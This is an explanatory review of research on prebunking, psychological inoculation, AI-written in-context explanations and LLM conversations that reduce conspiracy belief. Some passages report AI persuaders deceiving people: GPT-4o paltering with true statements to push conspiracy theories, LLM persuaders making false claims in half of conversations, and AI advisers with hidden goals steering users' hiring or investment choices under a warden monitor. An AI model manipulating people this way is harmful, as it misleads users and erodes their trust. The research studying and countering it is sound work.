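# Do Prebunking and AI Explanations Make People Less Susceptible to Misleading Arguments?

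## What inoculation, prebunking and in-context explanation are

Prebunking means preparing people for a misleading message before they encounter it. In inoculation, the best-studied kind, people are warned that someone may try to mislead them and given a weakened example of the attempt along with a refutation. The name comes from the social psychologist William McGuire, who in 1961 compared resistance to persuasion with immunity to a virus. In-context explanation is a comment that appears beside a message while a person is reading or talking and describes how the message may mislead. Few people could get such a comment on every text they read until large language models (LLMs), the AI systems behind chatbots, could write one on demand. These measures are all meant to lower susceptibility, which is how far a misleading argument shifts a person's belief, attitude or decision compared with not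 seeing it.

### One petition and five ways of meeting it

A petition against the scientific consensus on climate change shows how the measures differ. The Global Warming Petition Project, a website of the Oregon Institute of Science and Medicine, lists more than 31,000 signatories with science degrees who deny that greenhouse gases from human activity are disrupting the climate. Its organisers argue that there can be no consensus when so many scientists dissent. *Neutralizing misinformation through inoculation* (Cook, Lewandowsky and Ecker, 2017) used the website's text verbatim in an experiment and explained why it misleads. Anyone with a bachelor's degree in science can sign. The signatories are about 0.3% of the 10.6 million people who have graduated in science in the United States since 1970–71, and over 99% of the signatories have no expertise in climate science. Among publishing climate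 scientists, around 97% agree that humans are causing global warming.

The technique is called "fake experts" and uses spokespeople who seem to be experts but have no expertise in the relevant field. Zhou and Shen (2024), in *Processing of misinformation as motivational and cognitive biases*, list it with cherry-picking, impossible expectations and conspiracy theories among the features that most misinformation shares. It is also persuasive. When van der Linden, Leiserowitz and colleagues (2017), in *Inoculating the Public against Misinformation about Climate Change*, showed 1,000 Americans six contrarian statements, respondents rated the petition's claim the most familiar and the most convincing.

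A bare warning is the least one can give a reader who is about to open the petition's page. A sentence from the 2017 experiment of van der Linden and colleagues would serve as one: "some politically motivated groups use misleading tactics to try to convince the public" that scientists disagree. This warning puts the reader on guard but doesn't explain what to look for or how to reply. In the experiment, a short refutation followed the sentence, so participants got a minimal inoculation rather than a bare warning. *Effective mitigation of the belief perseverance bias after the retraction of misinformation* (Siebert and Siebert, 2023) concludes from earlier research that up-front warnings reduce people's later reliance on misinformation without eliminating it.

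A claim-based inoculation, which some psychologists call issue-based, addresses this particular petition. The longer version in the same 2017 experiment included the facts that some signatures are fraudulent, including those of Charles Darwin and members of the Spice Girls, and that fewer than 1% of signatories have a background in climate science. A reader who remembers these facts can answer the petition as soon as they see it. It is less clear that the facts would help against a petition on another subject.

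Technique-based inoculation is meant to fill that gap. Cook's team wrote a 358-word text that never mentioned the petition. It showed an old cigarette advertisement with the line "20,679 Physicians say 'Luckies are less irritating'", explained how the tobacco industry had used large numbers of apparent experts, and added that similar tactics turn up in the climate debate. Readers had to make the connection to the petition themselves. If this approach works, it should also work on future petitions. Researchers call this cross-protection, meaning resistance to misleading claims that the intervention did not mention.

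Many technique-based inoculations teach fallacies, which are recurring patterns of bad reasoning, such as presenting only two options when there are more. In *Psychological inoculation improves resilience against misinformation on social media*, Roozenbeek, van der Linden and colleagues (2022) made five videos of about 90 seconds, each on one manipulation technique. They used harmless, funny examples, including one from the cartoon *Family Guy*, so that no viewer would feel politically attacked. Watching a video or reading a text is passive inoculation. In active inoculation, people produce the counterarguments themselves, often in a game or quiz.

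In debunking, the reader sees the petition first and the fact-check afterwards, perhaps with the same facts about Darwin and the missing climatologists. Siebert and Siebert distinguish a retraction, which states only that the information was wrong, from a refutation, which explains why. Debunking has a well-documented weakness called the continued influence effect. People who are corrected usually believe the misinformation less than they did before, but more than people who never saw it. The American Psychological Association's consensus statement, *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation* (van der Linden, Albarracín and colleagues, 2025), attributes this to people not fully absorbing the correction or not recalling it later.

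An in-context explanation appears on the same screen as the petition. *Skeptik* (Fan, Lei and colleagues, 2025) describes a browser extension that uses an LLM to highlight doubtful sentences in online news and explain the possible fallacy, with hedged wording such as "This may be an example of...". On the petition's page, such a tool might highlight the figure of 31,000 and explain that a science degree does not make someone an expert on climate. *Iffy-Or-Not* (2025) presents a similar tool, and the five fallacies in its evaluation include appeal to authority and appeal to popularity, both of which the petition uses to some degree.

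When the persuader is a chatbot rather than a web page, the equivalent is a warden, a second AI model that watches the conversation and privately advises the user when it detects manipulation. After each of the persuader's messages, the warden in *LLM Wardens* (Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues, 2026) either sends the user a note or stays silent. It cannot block anything.

People use these terms more loosely than the definitions suggest. *Understanding the impact of persuasion techniques in climate change mis- and disinformation* points out that people also use "prebunking" for warnings and labels that do not meet the criteria of inoculation. Fan's team took inspiration from inoculation theory, but readers see their comments alongside the misleading text, which is at full strength. Whether such a comment helps readers with that text is a separate question from whether it teaches them anything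 lasting.

### False statements and misleading arguments

A misleading argument moves people towards a conclusion its reasons do not support, whether or not its statements are true. The petition includes forged names, such as Darwin's, but removing them would not improve the argument, because the signatures of 30,000 real science graduates would still not show what climate scientists think. Fan and colleagues give an example that contains an accurate figure. It argues that global warming saves lives because deaths from extreme weather in the United States have fallen by more than 98% in a century. The figure is correct, so checking it alone would not reveal the problem with the argument.

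The best-known real example is a 2021 *Chicago Tribune* headline, "A 'healthy' doctor died two weeks after getting a COVID-19 vaccine". The headline was accurate, but there was no evidence at the time that the vaccine had caused the death. The story was the most shared on Facebook in the first quarter of that year. According to Penn Engineering's *Reexamining Misinformation*, Jennifer Allen, Duncan Watts and David Rand later found that factual but vaccine-sceptical Facebook stories that fact-checkers had not flagged did 46 times as much to discourage vaccination as flagged misinformation.

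Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, had LLMs argue for or against a conspiracy theory that each participant was unsure about. When GPT-4o argued in favour without restriction, belief rose by about 12 points on a 100-point scale. When it was told to use only accurate arguments, explicitly false claims fell from about 23% of its claims to about 6%, and the gain in belief shrank to 4.6 points. The model could still mislead by paltering, which is the use of true statements to create a false impression. It picked suggestive facts, left out context, or set two true things side by side so that they implied a third. Costello and colleagues distinguish the local truth of each claim from the global truth of the conclusion, and argue that local truth may be a poor guide to global truth.

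Pure paltering, which is misleading people without saying anything false, seems to be rare where nothing prevents a persuader from lying. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) covers 3,563 conversations. LLM persuaders made false statements in 51% of conversations and misleading ones in 37%, compared with 49% and 25% for human persuaders. Only 51 conversations contained misleading statements and no false ones. Judges, both human and AI, agreed less about which statements were misleading than about any other category. This is a problem for automating the detection of misleading arguments, because an AI adviser cannot be very reliable about a category on which the people checking it disagree.

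The distinction also affects what the studies can show. Researchers define misinformation differently. Siebert and Siebert restrict the word to information that people first take as accurate and that later proves false, while the American Psychological Association's statement includes anything "otherwise misleading". The test material varies in the same way. Roozenbeek's team wrote posts that used a manipulation technique but did not necessarily make a false claim, whereas most headline studies ask people to tell true news from stories that fact-checkers have rated false. Success at the headline task is only indirect evidence that people can resist misleading arguments, because a reader can do well by knowing the facts or distrusting an odd-looking source, without noticing any flaw in reasoning.

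### The standard experiment

In nearly all the studies, researchers recruit people online and randomly assign them to a treatment or a placebo, so that the groups differ only by chance and in what they saw. Participants then see the misleading material and rate it. A few studies retest them days or weeks later.

The laboratory studies by Roozenbeek and colleagues are typical. Participants watched either an inoculation video or a neutral one of similar length, then rated ten invented social media posts. Each post appeared at random in either a manipulative version or a neutral version of similar content and length. The neutral posts matter as much as the manipulative ones because, without them, a video that only made viewers more negative about social media would appear to work.

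Cook's petition experiment had four groups, which read nothing, only the inoculation, only the misleading petition, or the inoculation followed by the petition. Participants then estimated the percentage of climate scientists who agree that humans are warming the planet. The average estimate was 54.5% with no text, 50.4% after the inoculation alone, 44.5% after the petition alone and 51.6% when the inoculation came before the petition. The inoculation-only group lets researchers see whether the treatment shifts opinion when there is no misleading message to resist. These averages are noisy, and the difference in protection fell just short of statistical significance. A clearer finding was that the petition polarised people according to their support for free markets, and the inoculation removed that effect.

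The other variation is to ask the same question before and after the message. In a 2017 experiment by van der Linden and colleagues, participants estimated the scientific consensus on climate change twice. To disguise the purpose, the researchers presented climate as one topic drawn at random from twenty. A control group solved a word puzzle between the two estimates, and its estimate moved by a third of a point. The petition on its own lowered the estimate by nine points. Susceptibility, as defined above, is that drop measured against the change in the puzzle group.

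Experiments with AI conversation need a placebo that is also a conversation, since people may respond to the attention or novelty of the chat. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (2026) tested both believers and doubters of new conspiracy theories about an assassination attempt. Half talked with an LLM that used evidence to argue against such theories. A quarter read static information, and the remaining quarter, as a placebo, debated with the LLM whether cats or dogs make better companions.

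### What the outcomes measure

Studies repeatedly measure five kinds of outcome. Participants rate how reliable or trustworthy a message is. They name the technique it uses, usually from a short list. For example, the correct answer for a headline that offered a choice between improving education and dealing with street crime was "false dichotomy". Participants also report how far they agree with the message's conclusion, as in the estimates of scientific consensus, and how likely they would be to share the message. More rarely, they make a decision. In Wachowiak's study, for instance, participants talked to an AI adviser that in some cases had a hidden goal, then chose which of two candidates to hire or which fund to invest in. The researchers counted how often the choice matched that goal.

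One of these outcomes often changes without the others. Roozenbeek's video on scapegoating improved viewers' recognition of the technique by 0.28 standard deviations, but had no significant effect on how well they told trustworthy posts from untrustworthy ones or on what they would share. *Psychological Inoculation for Credibility Assessment, Sharing Intention, and Discernment of Misinformation*, a meta-analysis of 42 studies, found that inoculated people rated misinformation as less credible, but their intention to share it did not reliably fall. In experiments by Costello and colleagues, most of the AI models strongly shifted participants' private beliefs in whichever direction the researchers assigned. But what participants said they would post in public shifted far more after conversations against a conspiracy theory than after conversations for one.

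There are ordinary reasons for this. A person may spot a fallacy and still have other grounds for accepting the conclusion. Sharing puts a person's reputation at stake, and people also share things they don't believe because they find them entertaining. Decisions depend on money, habit and the available alternatives as well as on belief. The American Psychological Association's statement describes the effects of misinformation as very large on beliefs, considerably smaller on attitudes, and small on average on intentions. There may therefore be little effect on attitudes and intentions for a treatment to counteract. So the outcome matters when someone reports that inoculation "works". Recognizing a technique is the easiest thing to teach in ninety seconds, but it is also the furthest from what most people want to protect.

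All the ratings can reflect both discernment, which is the ability to tell reliable from misleading content, and response bias, which is a general tendency to judge all content reliable or all content unreliable. Researchers can separate the two with signal detection methods from perception research.

### Three views of protection, and a doubt about all of them

Supporters of training people beforehand argue that fact-checks are slow and never reach many of the people who need them, and that a handful of misleading techniques recur across thousands of claims. Others prefer to answer the specific claim with evidence. They argue that people hold a mistaken belief for particular reasons and give it up when someone addresses those reasons with facts, which an LLM can now do for each person. A third group would rather advise people while they read or talk, when the misleading message is in front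 of them and they don't have to remember an earlier lesson. Sceptics suspect that all three approaches mostly teach distrust. *Prominent misinformation interventions reduce misperceptions but increase scepticism* (Hoes, Aitken and colleagues, 2024) tested fact-checks, media literacy tips and news coverage of misinformation on 6,127 people in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong. In the United States and Poland, the interventions reduced belief in true claims as well as false ones; in Hong Kong the effects were mostly not significant. People may not be especially gullible to begin with. *Spotting false news and doubting true news* (Pfänder and Altay, 2025), which pooled 67 articles on how people judge news, found that participants could generally tell true stories from false ones and that, when they erred, they tended to doubt true stories.

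## The case for teaching resistance in advance

People who are good at telling true news from false may still hold beliefs they have never had to defend, and inoculation research began with such beliefs. During the Second World War, the United States Army asked a group of psychologists how to stop soldiers from accepting optimistic talk that the war would soon be over. The group compared one-sided messages with messages that gave both sides. *Resistance to Persuasion* (Vinson, 1978), a thesis that reviews this early work, reports that in 1953 Arthur Lumsdaine and Irving Janis found that people who had heard both sides resisted later propaganda better than people who had heard only one. William McGuire then tried to explain why hearing both sides helped.

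McGuire (1961), in *The Effectiveness of Supportive and Refutational Defenses in Immunizing and Restoring Beliefs*, argued that people protect their beliefs mainly by avoiding opposing arguments. This keeps them confident but gives them no practice in answering objections. McGuire compared such a person to someone raised in a germ-free environment, who has never had to fight off an infection.

### McGuire's mechanism

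McGuire wanted to test this on beliefs that people had almost never heard disputed, which he called cultural truisms, and he found them in health advice. According to Vinson, at least three-quarters of the students he tested marked the top of a 15-point scale for statements such as "Mental illness is not contagious". McGuire's treatment of another truism, that everyone should see a doctor at least once a year, shows each step of the mechanism.

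The first step is threat, which in this research means realising that one's belief is open to attack. McGuire gave students an essay of about 600 words that opened by calling the yearly check-up an obviously good idea, then mentioned that one occasionally hears misguided objections to it, for instance that check-ups for everyone would swamp medical facilities. Students who had never heard an objection now knew that some existed. This gave them a motive to look for reasons for their belief, which is the second step. They had lacked that motive while the belief seemed beyond question.

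The rest of the essay refuted the objections in detail. These objections are the weakened dose. The student meets them briefly and along with their refutations, so they stimulate the defences without overcoming them, as McGuire put it in another paper of the same year. The student comes away with some ready answers and some practice in arguing for the belief, and may collect more support over the following days. In McGuire's study, the full attack was an essay of the same length that cited modern research against yearly check-ups. By the time it comes, the student has a motive to resist it and arguments to use against it.

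McGuire could also explain why giving people more reasons for what they already believe should do little. A student who thinks a belief is obvious sees no need for an essay defending it and hardly takes it in.

The claim that people cannot defend their truisms has some direct support. Foster (1968), in *The Effects of Type of Communication Issue and Initial Opinion Strength*, reports that when McGuire and Demetrios Papageorgis asked students to write a defence of a truism without an outline, about half produced one argument or none. But Foster doubted that truisms were special. In a pilot study, undergraduates wrote about as many arguments against truisms as against more debatable statements. This weakens the idea that people can't think of objections to a truism, but thinking of an objection is a different skill from answering one.

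### The experiments on health beliefs

McGuire and Papageorgis published the first experiment in 1961. Students read or wrote a defence of a truism and two days later read an essay attacking it. Supportive defences gave only reasons for the belief, while refutational defences raised the arguments against it and answered them. Vinson reports that belief averaged 12.62 on the 15-point scale with neither defence nor attack. An attack without a defence lowered the average to 6.64, between "probably false" and "uncertain". When a supportive defence came before the attack, the average was 7.39, not reliably better than with no defence. With a refutational defence it was about 10.3, so refutation prevented roughly three-fifths of the drop.

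Before the attack, the supportive essays had seemed to work best. Students who got a supportive defence and faced no attack averaged about 14.3. McGuire called this the "paper tiger" effect, and because of it inoculation researchers distrust any measure of a treatment's effect taken before people have met an opposing message.

Reading refutations also worked better than writing them in that experiment. Students who read them ended above 11, while those who wrote their own ended a little above 9. This fits badly with the later enthusiasm for games and other active inoculations, although in another of McGuire's experiments writing did better than reading when the attack used arguments that the defence had not covered.

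In the first experiment, the refutations answered the same arguments that the attack later used, so students may simply have remembered the answers. *The Generality of Immunity to Persuasion Produced by Pre-exposure to Weakened Counterarguments* (Papageorgis and McGuire, 1961) therefore tested whether refuting some arguments protects a belief against others. The attack came a week after the defence. Without a defence, belief fell from 13.23 to 5.73. Students who had read refutations of different arguments averaged 8.70 after the attack, and those who had read refutations of the same arguments did not do significantly better.

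The experiment also gave some evidence of how the protection spread. Students without a defence rated the credibility of the attacking essay at 53.69 out of 70 on average, while those who had read refutations of other arguments rated it at 46.52, so seeing some objections refuted had made the rest less credible. There was little evidence that the refutations also helped students build arguments of their own. Students who had read them listed slightly more arguments, and judges rated these slightly higher, but neither difference was reliable.

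The result changed when there was no delay between defence and attack. In his *Sociometry* paper, McGuire gave 168 students both within one two-hour session. Belief stood at 12.44 with no messages and at 9.94 after an undefended attack. Refuting the attack's arguments in advance kept it at 12.16, nearly complete protection. Refuting different arguments gave no protection, and belief ended at 9.96. When students got a supportive essay along with this second refutation, it ended at about 11.3.

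McGuire thought that refuting one argument protects against another mostly by prompting people to look for support for their belief, which takes time. A supportive essay is useless alone, but it gives readers that support immediately once a refutation has made them want it. He predicted that protection against new arguments would grow and then fade. A 1962 follow-up found that this protection was stronger after two days than immediately, and weaker again after a week.

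In the same year, McGuire and Papageorgis tested the role of threat by warning some students that an attack was coming. Forewarned students averaged 11.67 after the attack, and the others averaged 10.93. The whole gain came from students who had received supportive essays, which had given them no other reason to feel that their belief was vulnerable. Of the early results, this one matches the theory most closely.

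### Replication and meta-analysis

These were small experiments by modern standards, and McGuire reported too few statistics for later researchers to judge them fully. Fransen, Mollen and colleagues (2023), in *Sixty Years Later*, repeated the first one with 679 students at Dutch universities, using an original topic (updated from penicillin to antibiotics) and a new one, the importance of investing in education. The attack came two to seven days after the treatment. Belief fell by 2.22 points among students with no treatment, 2.40 among those with supportive essays, and 1.40 among those who were inoculated.

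The replication succeeded, but the advantage of inoculation over no treatment was about half as large as the researchers' conservative estimate for 1961. The advantage was clear on education, where scores fell 1.74 points with inoculation and 3.04 without it. On antibiotics they fell 1.06 and 1.40 points, a difference that was not significant. Fransen and colleagues suspect that the essays, which were more than sixty years old, had lost some credibility.

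They also had trouble finding truisms, the sheltered beliefs for which McGuire designed his theory, which have become scarce. In their pilot test, none of McGuire's original beliefs reached an average of 13, and they excluded 188 students from the main study who doubted one of the two beliefs from the start. Vinson had noticed the same problem as early as 1978, when only a quarter of the answers to his questions about brushing one's teeth after every meal were at the top of the scale.

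Banas and Rains published the standard meta-analysis in 2010, pooling 54 tests. They could not include McGuire's own tests because the statistics were missing. Inoculation beat no treatment by about 0.4 standard deviations (Cohen's *d*) and supportive messages by about 0.2. By the usual conventions, the first effect is between small and medium and the second is small. Fransen's team, which included Rains, cites these effects as Cohen's *f* values of 0.21 and 0.11, which are doubled here to give *d* for two groups. Only about half the studies compared inoculation with supportive messages, although McGuire's theory depends on that comparison.

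Banas and Rains found much less support for McGuire's explanation of how the treatment works than for the treatment itself. Studies in which people felt more threatened did not produce significantly more resistance. Protection was about the same against immediate attacks and attacks after a moderate delay, and declined after about two weeks, whereas McGuire had predicted that it would rise before falling. Refuting the arguments used in the later attack and refuting different ones worked equally well.

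The result on threat may be weak evidence about threat itself. Nearly every inoculation message raises an objection and therefore carries some threat, so the studies may not have varied enough in threat to show a difference. In *Threat and/in Inoculation Theory*, Compton still regards threat as the link between the medical analogy and the psychology, and sets out five directions for research on it.

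### From truisms to disputed beliefs

Most of the subjects on which people now want protection, such as vaccines and climate change, are disputed, unlike the value of brushing one's teeth. McGuire warned against assuming that his results would carry over to such subjects. People who know that a belief is controversial already feel the threat, so they should make better use of supportive arguments. They might even avoid a refutational message because it reminds them how strong the other side is. On a strict reading of the theory, then, disputed subjects lack the condition that made inoculation necessary, which is that people don't feel their belief is under threat.

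Albert Pryor and Thomas Steinfatt answered in 1978 with the medical analogy. A measles vaccination can still help someone who has had chickenpox, because the patient only needs to be free of measles. In the same way, a person who has heard a belief disputed only needs to be unfamiliar with the particular attack. Vinson describes the accompanying experiment, which used beliefs that people held strongly, moderately or barely. For barely held beliefs, refuting in advance the same arguments used in the attack gave protection both immediately and a week later, while supportive messages gave none. For strongly held beliefs, every type of defence worked, including the supportive one, much as McGuire had expected once a belief was no longer a truism.

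Other studies tested inoculation on disputed beliefs. Quereshi and Strauss (1980), in *Immunization of a controverted belief through group discussion*, had people defend a contested belief in a group discussion and found some support for an inoculating effect. In the 2017 climate experiment by van der Linden and colleagues, participants across the political spectrum who received either the short or the long inoculation gave estimates of the scientific consensus that moved closer to the real figure, even though they also saw the petition.

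That result is encouraging, but some of the change must come from participants being given the answer. The inoculation text stated that 97% of climate scientists agree, and the researchers then measured how much agreement participants thought there was. When part of the audience already holds the mistaken view, such a message is partly ordinary persuasion, which makes it harder to tell how much resistance it creates. Banas and Rains's average remains the better evidence for this extension, since later inoculation studies have often dealt with contested topics.

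### From single claims to shared techniques

The practical reason for the other extension is that nobody can write a separate inoculation for every misleading claim on the internet, as Roozenbeek and van der Linden (2021) point out in *Inoculation Theory and Misinformation*, a report for NATO's Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence. They also prefer to judge a message by whether it manipulates people, because its truth can be hard to establish and its author's intentions even harder.

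Their example of a true but potentially misleading statement concerns the Johnson & Johnson COVID-19 vaccine. American health officials found a plausible causal link between the vaccine and a rare clotting disorder that had caused deaths. Without context, that sounds like a serious risk, but by July 2021 there were 38 confirmed cases among more than 12.8 million doses, or about one in 337,000. A fact-checker who looked only at the first statement would have to rate it true. The example only partly supports the case for teaching techniques, because leaving out the denominator is not among the techniques in the five videos that Roozenbeek later tested. Someone who had watched all five would have no special reason to ask how many doses had been given.

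Fransen and colleagues object on theoretical grounds to lessons about manipulation techniques. In McGuire's experiments, the treatment was always about the same topic as the attack. It led people to think of arguments for their own position, which strengthened their belief and made them more resistant. Lessons about manipulation techniques instead teach people to recognise a suspect message, but a person can recognise that a message is misleading and still be influenced by it.

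Cambridge researchers reply that the treatment keeps both parts of an inoculation, a warning and a refuted weak dose, and changes only what it refutes. Earlier research also gives reason to expect the effect to spread. In Papageorgis and McGuire's study, students found new arguments less credible after reading refutations of other arguments. *Examining the Blanket of Protection Conferred by Inoculation* (2016) tested attitudes on topics the inoculation had not covered. On two of the three, inoculated people felt more threat, argued back more and changed their attitudes less, and arguing back appeared to account for most of the protection.

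This answers the objection that technique-based inoculation has nothing to do with the original, but it doesn't fully answer the point about process. Participants in the 2016 study were still defending particular attitudes, whereas a lesson about false dichotomies gives people no position to defend. The newer treatments therefore have to be judged by their own results, not by the experiments on truisms.

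### Bad News

Roozenbeek and van der Linden chose games partly because people play them voluntarily, and partly because they expected the effort of learning how a technique works to strengthen the lesson. The best known of these games is *Bad News*, a free browser game from the University of Cambridge and DROG, a Dutch group that works on disinformation. The player is a fake news producer who starts as an anonymous social media user, chooses what to post at each stage and ends as a "fake news tycoon". Each of the six levels covers one technique: impersonating other people or organisations, provoking emotion, polarising an audience, spreading conspiracy theories, discrediting critics and trolling.

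In McGuire's terms, the player makes the weakened dose instead of receiving it. The refutation is less explicit than in a McGuire essay, because the player learns how a technique fools people by using it on an imaginary audience.

The first evaluation used a voluntary survey inside the game, which received more than 15,000 responses. Players rated tweets that used a misinformation technique as less reliable after playing than before. The survey had no control group, and respondents had chosen to play and to fill it in, so the result could partly reflect who they were or the effect of rating similar tweets twice. Roozenbeek and van der Linden report that later randomised trials, in one of which the control group played *Tetris*, found the same fall in perceived reliability and also a rise in people's confidence in their judgements. The effect held across education levels, political views and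 five language versions of the game. Researchers who later reanalysed studies of the games dispute whether players learn to tell misleading content from reliable content or merely trust all of it less.

Other games followed, including *Harmony Square*, which was made with the US State Department. It deals with political polarisation and is set in a peaceful town.

### The videos

A prebunking game requires a willing player and several minutes. Roozenbeek and colleagues worked with Google's Jigsaw unit to make ninety-second videos instead. Each video opens with a warning, refutes one manipulation technique and ends with a comic example, which serves as the weakened dose. The five techniques are emotionally manipulative language, incoherence (arguments that contradict one another), false dichotomies, scapegoating and ad hominem attacks (attacks on a person instead of their argument).

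Roozenbeek's team tested each video in a separate experiment with between 1,072 and 1,095 Americans. The control group watched a video about freezer burn. Participants saw ten posts, each either manipulative or neutral, and rated on a seven-point scale how much they agreed that the post used the technique, that it was trustworthy and that they would share it. They also rated their confidence in spotting the technique. The table gives each video's effect as Cohen's *d*. For every outcome except confidence, this is the improvement in telling manipulative posts from neutral ones.

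| Technique in the video | Recognising the technique | Confidence | Judging trustworthiness | Sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional language | 0.49 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.21 |
| Incoherence | 0.62 | 0.04 (not significant) | 0.19 | 0.10 (not significant) |
| False dichotomies | 0.68 | 0.48 | 0.32 | 0.22 |
| Scapegoating | 0.28 | 0.35 | 0.10 (not significant) | 0.11 (not significant) |
| Ad hominem attacks | 0.45 | 0.24 | 0.19 | 0.19 |

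These effect sizes can be converted into the chance that a randomly chosen person who saw the video scores higher than a randomly chosen person who did not. That chance would be 50% if the video had no effect. It is about 69% for the largest effect in the table, 0.68, and about 56% for an effect of 0.21, the figure for sharing after the emotional language video.

A sixth experiment, with 1,068 people, repeated the test of the emotional language video a year later and found larger effects: 0.67 for recognition, 0.44 for trustworthiness and 0.34 for sharing. It also varied the order of the questions, in case asking people whether a post was manipulative made them more careful about sharing it, but the order made no significant difference. Across the six experiments, the researchers compared people by politics, education, analytical thinking, belief in conspiracy theories and other factors,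 and found no consistent differences in how well the videos worked.

People in the control group were already better at spotting scapegoating and incoherence than the other techniques. This left less to teach, which plausibly explains the weaker results for those two.

For comparison, Roozenbeek and colleagues cite an effect of 0.20 for short written tips on how to spot false news. This comparison somewhat overstates the videos' advantage, because viewers who have just learned what a false dichotomy is must then say whether a post contains one, which is close to a test on the lesson. The figures for trustworthiness and sharing are a better guide to what people might do with what they learned, and those are near the effect of the tips. The experiments did not measure whether people had come to accept what a post argued for, so they did not test susceptibility in the strict sense of a shift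 in belief or decision.

The experiments do show that the lesson carries over to new subjects, since none of the posts dealt with the topics used in the videos. Their design could not test whether a lesson on one technique also helps with another. Roozenbeek and colleagues point to an earlier study by Stephan Lewandowsky and Muhsin Yesilada, in which inoculation videos made people more resistant to both Islamist and Islamophobic material.

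### Why its supporters think it scales

Much of the argument for prebunking at scale rests on the limits of correcting false claims afterward. Fact-checks reach people unevenly, and Roozenbeek and van der Linden point out that seeing a claim repeatedly can make it feel true. They also cite an experiment in which researchers replied with a link to a fact-checking site to 2,000 Twitter users who had shared false political news. Afterward, those users retweeted lower-quality news, in more toxic language. Teaching people beforehand avoids telling anyone they have made a mistake.

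A lesson on a technique also stays current as the news changes, because its producers don't have to predict which claims will use the technique. Supporters hope that viewers on either side will see the nonpolitical videos as less biased than a fact-check of their own party. Inoculations against specific claims have lacked these advantages, although AI systems may make them quicker and easier to produce.

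The videos can run as advertisements, so viewers only have to watch without skipping. When Roozenbeek's team ran two of them on YouTube, each view of at least thirty seconds cost about five cents. At that price, a hundred million views would cost around five million dollars, and the researchers suggest that platforms could lower the cost by donating advertising space.

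## The case for answering the specific claim with evidence

Inoculation videos don't address particular claims, which keeps them from going out of date but also limits what they can do. For example, someone might believe that NASA faked the Moon landing because the flag seems to wave in a place without air. A lesson on scapegoating or false dichotomies won't help this person much. Learning that a horizontal rod along the top edge held the Apollo flag out would help more. If people do change their minds when someone addresses their own reasons, general lessons about manipulation are a weak substitute for evidence.

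Much of the research on conspiracy theories used to suggest that believers disregard evidence against their theories because the theories meet psychological needs, such as the need for certainty or for control over events. In 2024, *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, by Costello, Pennycook and Rand, offered a simpler explanation for why believers seem unmoved by evidence. Believers often know a great deal about their theory, much of it wrong, and can out-argue a sceptic who has read less. They also rely on different evidence from one another, so a standard rebuttal may miss whatever convinced a particular person. An LLM can draw on information about almost any theory and fit its reply to what that person has said.

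### The conversation experiments

Costello and colleagues first asked each participant to describe a conspiracy theory they found credible, and then the evidence or events that had led them to believe it. GPT-4 Turbo condensed what each participant wrote into a single sentence, which the participant rated from 0 (definitely false) through 50 (uncertain) to 100 (definitely true). The analysis included only people who had described an actual conspiracy theory and rated it at 50 or above.

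The researchers then gave the model the participant's words and rating, and told it to persuade the person that the theory was unsupported. Participants knew they were talking to an AI. Each participant exchanged three rounds of messages with the model over about eight minutes, and the model's replies were often hundreds of words long. Afterwards, participants rated the same sentence again.

People in the control group, 40% of the sample, had a conversation of the same length about the American medical system, their experiences with firefighters, or whether cats or dogs are better. The control group was needed because people who start near the top of a scale have more room to move down than up, so some ratings would fall the second time whatever the conversation was about.

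The two main experiments included 2,190 believers. Belief fell by 16.8 points more in the treatment group than in the control group in the first experiment, and by 12.3 points more in the second. Treated participants lost about a fifth of their belief in both. In the first experiment, 27.4% of treated participants ended below the midpoint of 50, compared with 2.4% of controls, but nearly three-quarters of treated participants still rated their theory at 50 or higher. The effect was smaller, at 11 points, in a further test on a survey panel known for inattentive respondents.

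The effect also lasted. When the researchers contacted participants from the first experiment again after ten days and after two months, belief had not changed significantly since the end of the conversation. About 14% did not respond. Even if all of them had returned to their original ratings, the average effect would still have been 12.7 points.

The conversations also reduced belief in political conspiracy theories, by about 11 points for theories about fraud in the 2020 US presidential election and about 12 for theories about COVID-19. Belief fell less, by about 6 points, among people who called their theory extremely important to their view of the world, though the drop was still significant. Costello's team recruited paid survey-takers in the United States and acknowledges that active members of conspiracy groups might respond differently.

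An AI could persuade people with false claims. A professional fact-checker reviewed 128 claims from a set of example conversations and rated 127 true, one misleading and none false. A few participants had named a conspiracy that really happened, such as MK Ultra, the CIA's secret programme of experiments on people, and their belief did not fall significantly. These participants made up only 1.2% of cases, so this is weak evidence that the model was not simply talking people out of whatever they believed.

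### Which part of the conversation changes minds

Besides presenting evidence, the AI in these conversations was polite and patient, wrote at length, and might have struck people as neutral. Any of these could have caused the effect. *Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026) therefore removed possible causes one at a time. Its first experiment compared seven variations with a baseline closely modelled on the 2024 conversation. The 1,290 participants started with an average belief of about 82.

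| Version | What the researchers changed | Average fall in belief (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Nothing | 10.9 |
| Just-the-Facts | They told the AI to inform, not persuade | 11.6 |
| Concise | They told the AI to keep its replies as short as possible while still persuading | 13.8 |
| Overt | They told participants that the AI would try to change their minds | 9.1 |
| Adversarial | They presented the conversation as a debate | 11.9 |
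| Abstracted Summary | They left the participant's own evidence out of the sentence to rate | 13.3 |
| Belief-First Rating | They asked for the first rating before participants set out their evidence | 10.3 |
| No Facts | They told the AI to persuade without evidence or reasoning | 3.8 |

Only the No Facts version did clearly worse than the baseline. The AI still told participants that the theory was false, but it relied on analogies, stories and appeals to feeling. In 91% of these conversations, its first message asked the participant to think about the people affected, such as the victims and first responders of 9/11. It made less than one specific factual claim per conversation, compared with about 13 in the other versions. About 6% of participants who started above the midpoint ended below it, versus 16.5% in the baseline.

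The Concise version cut the AI's side from 1,226 words to 588 and the number of claims by about a third, yet belief fell at least as much. When the model had to be brief, it kept most of its evidence and dropped the friendly remarks. This suggests that a few relevant facts are enough, and that participants were not just worn down by the volume of text.

The Overt version is the most relevant to anyone who wants to use such a system openly. People who knew in advance that the AI would try to change their minds moved 9.1 points, slightly less than the baseline. The difference could easily be due to chance, as the plausible range ran from an effect about 6 points smaller than the baseline to one about 2.5 points larger. For every variation except No Facts, the researchers put the probability that it kept at least half of the baseline effect at 97% or more. So disclosure doesn't remove the effect,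 but it might reduce it noticeably.

The two changes to the rating procedure addressed a different concern. If people rate a sentence that includes their own evidence, they might lower their rating only because they have given up that evidence, while still believing the theory. Neither leaving the evidence out nor asking for the first rating earlier made a detectable difference.

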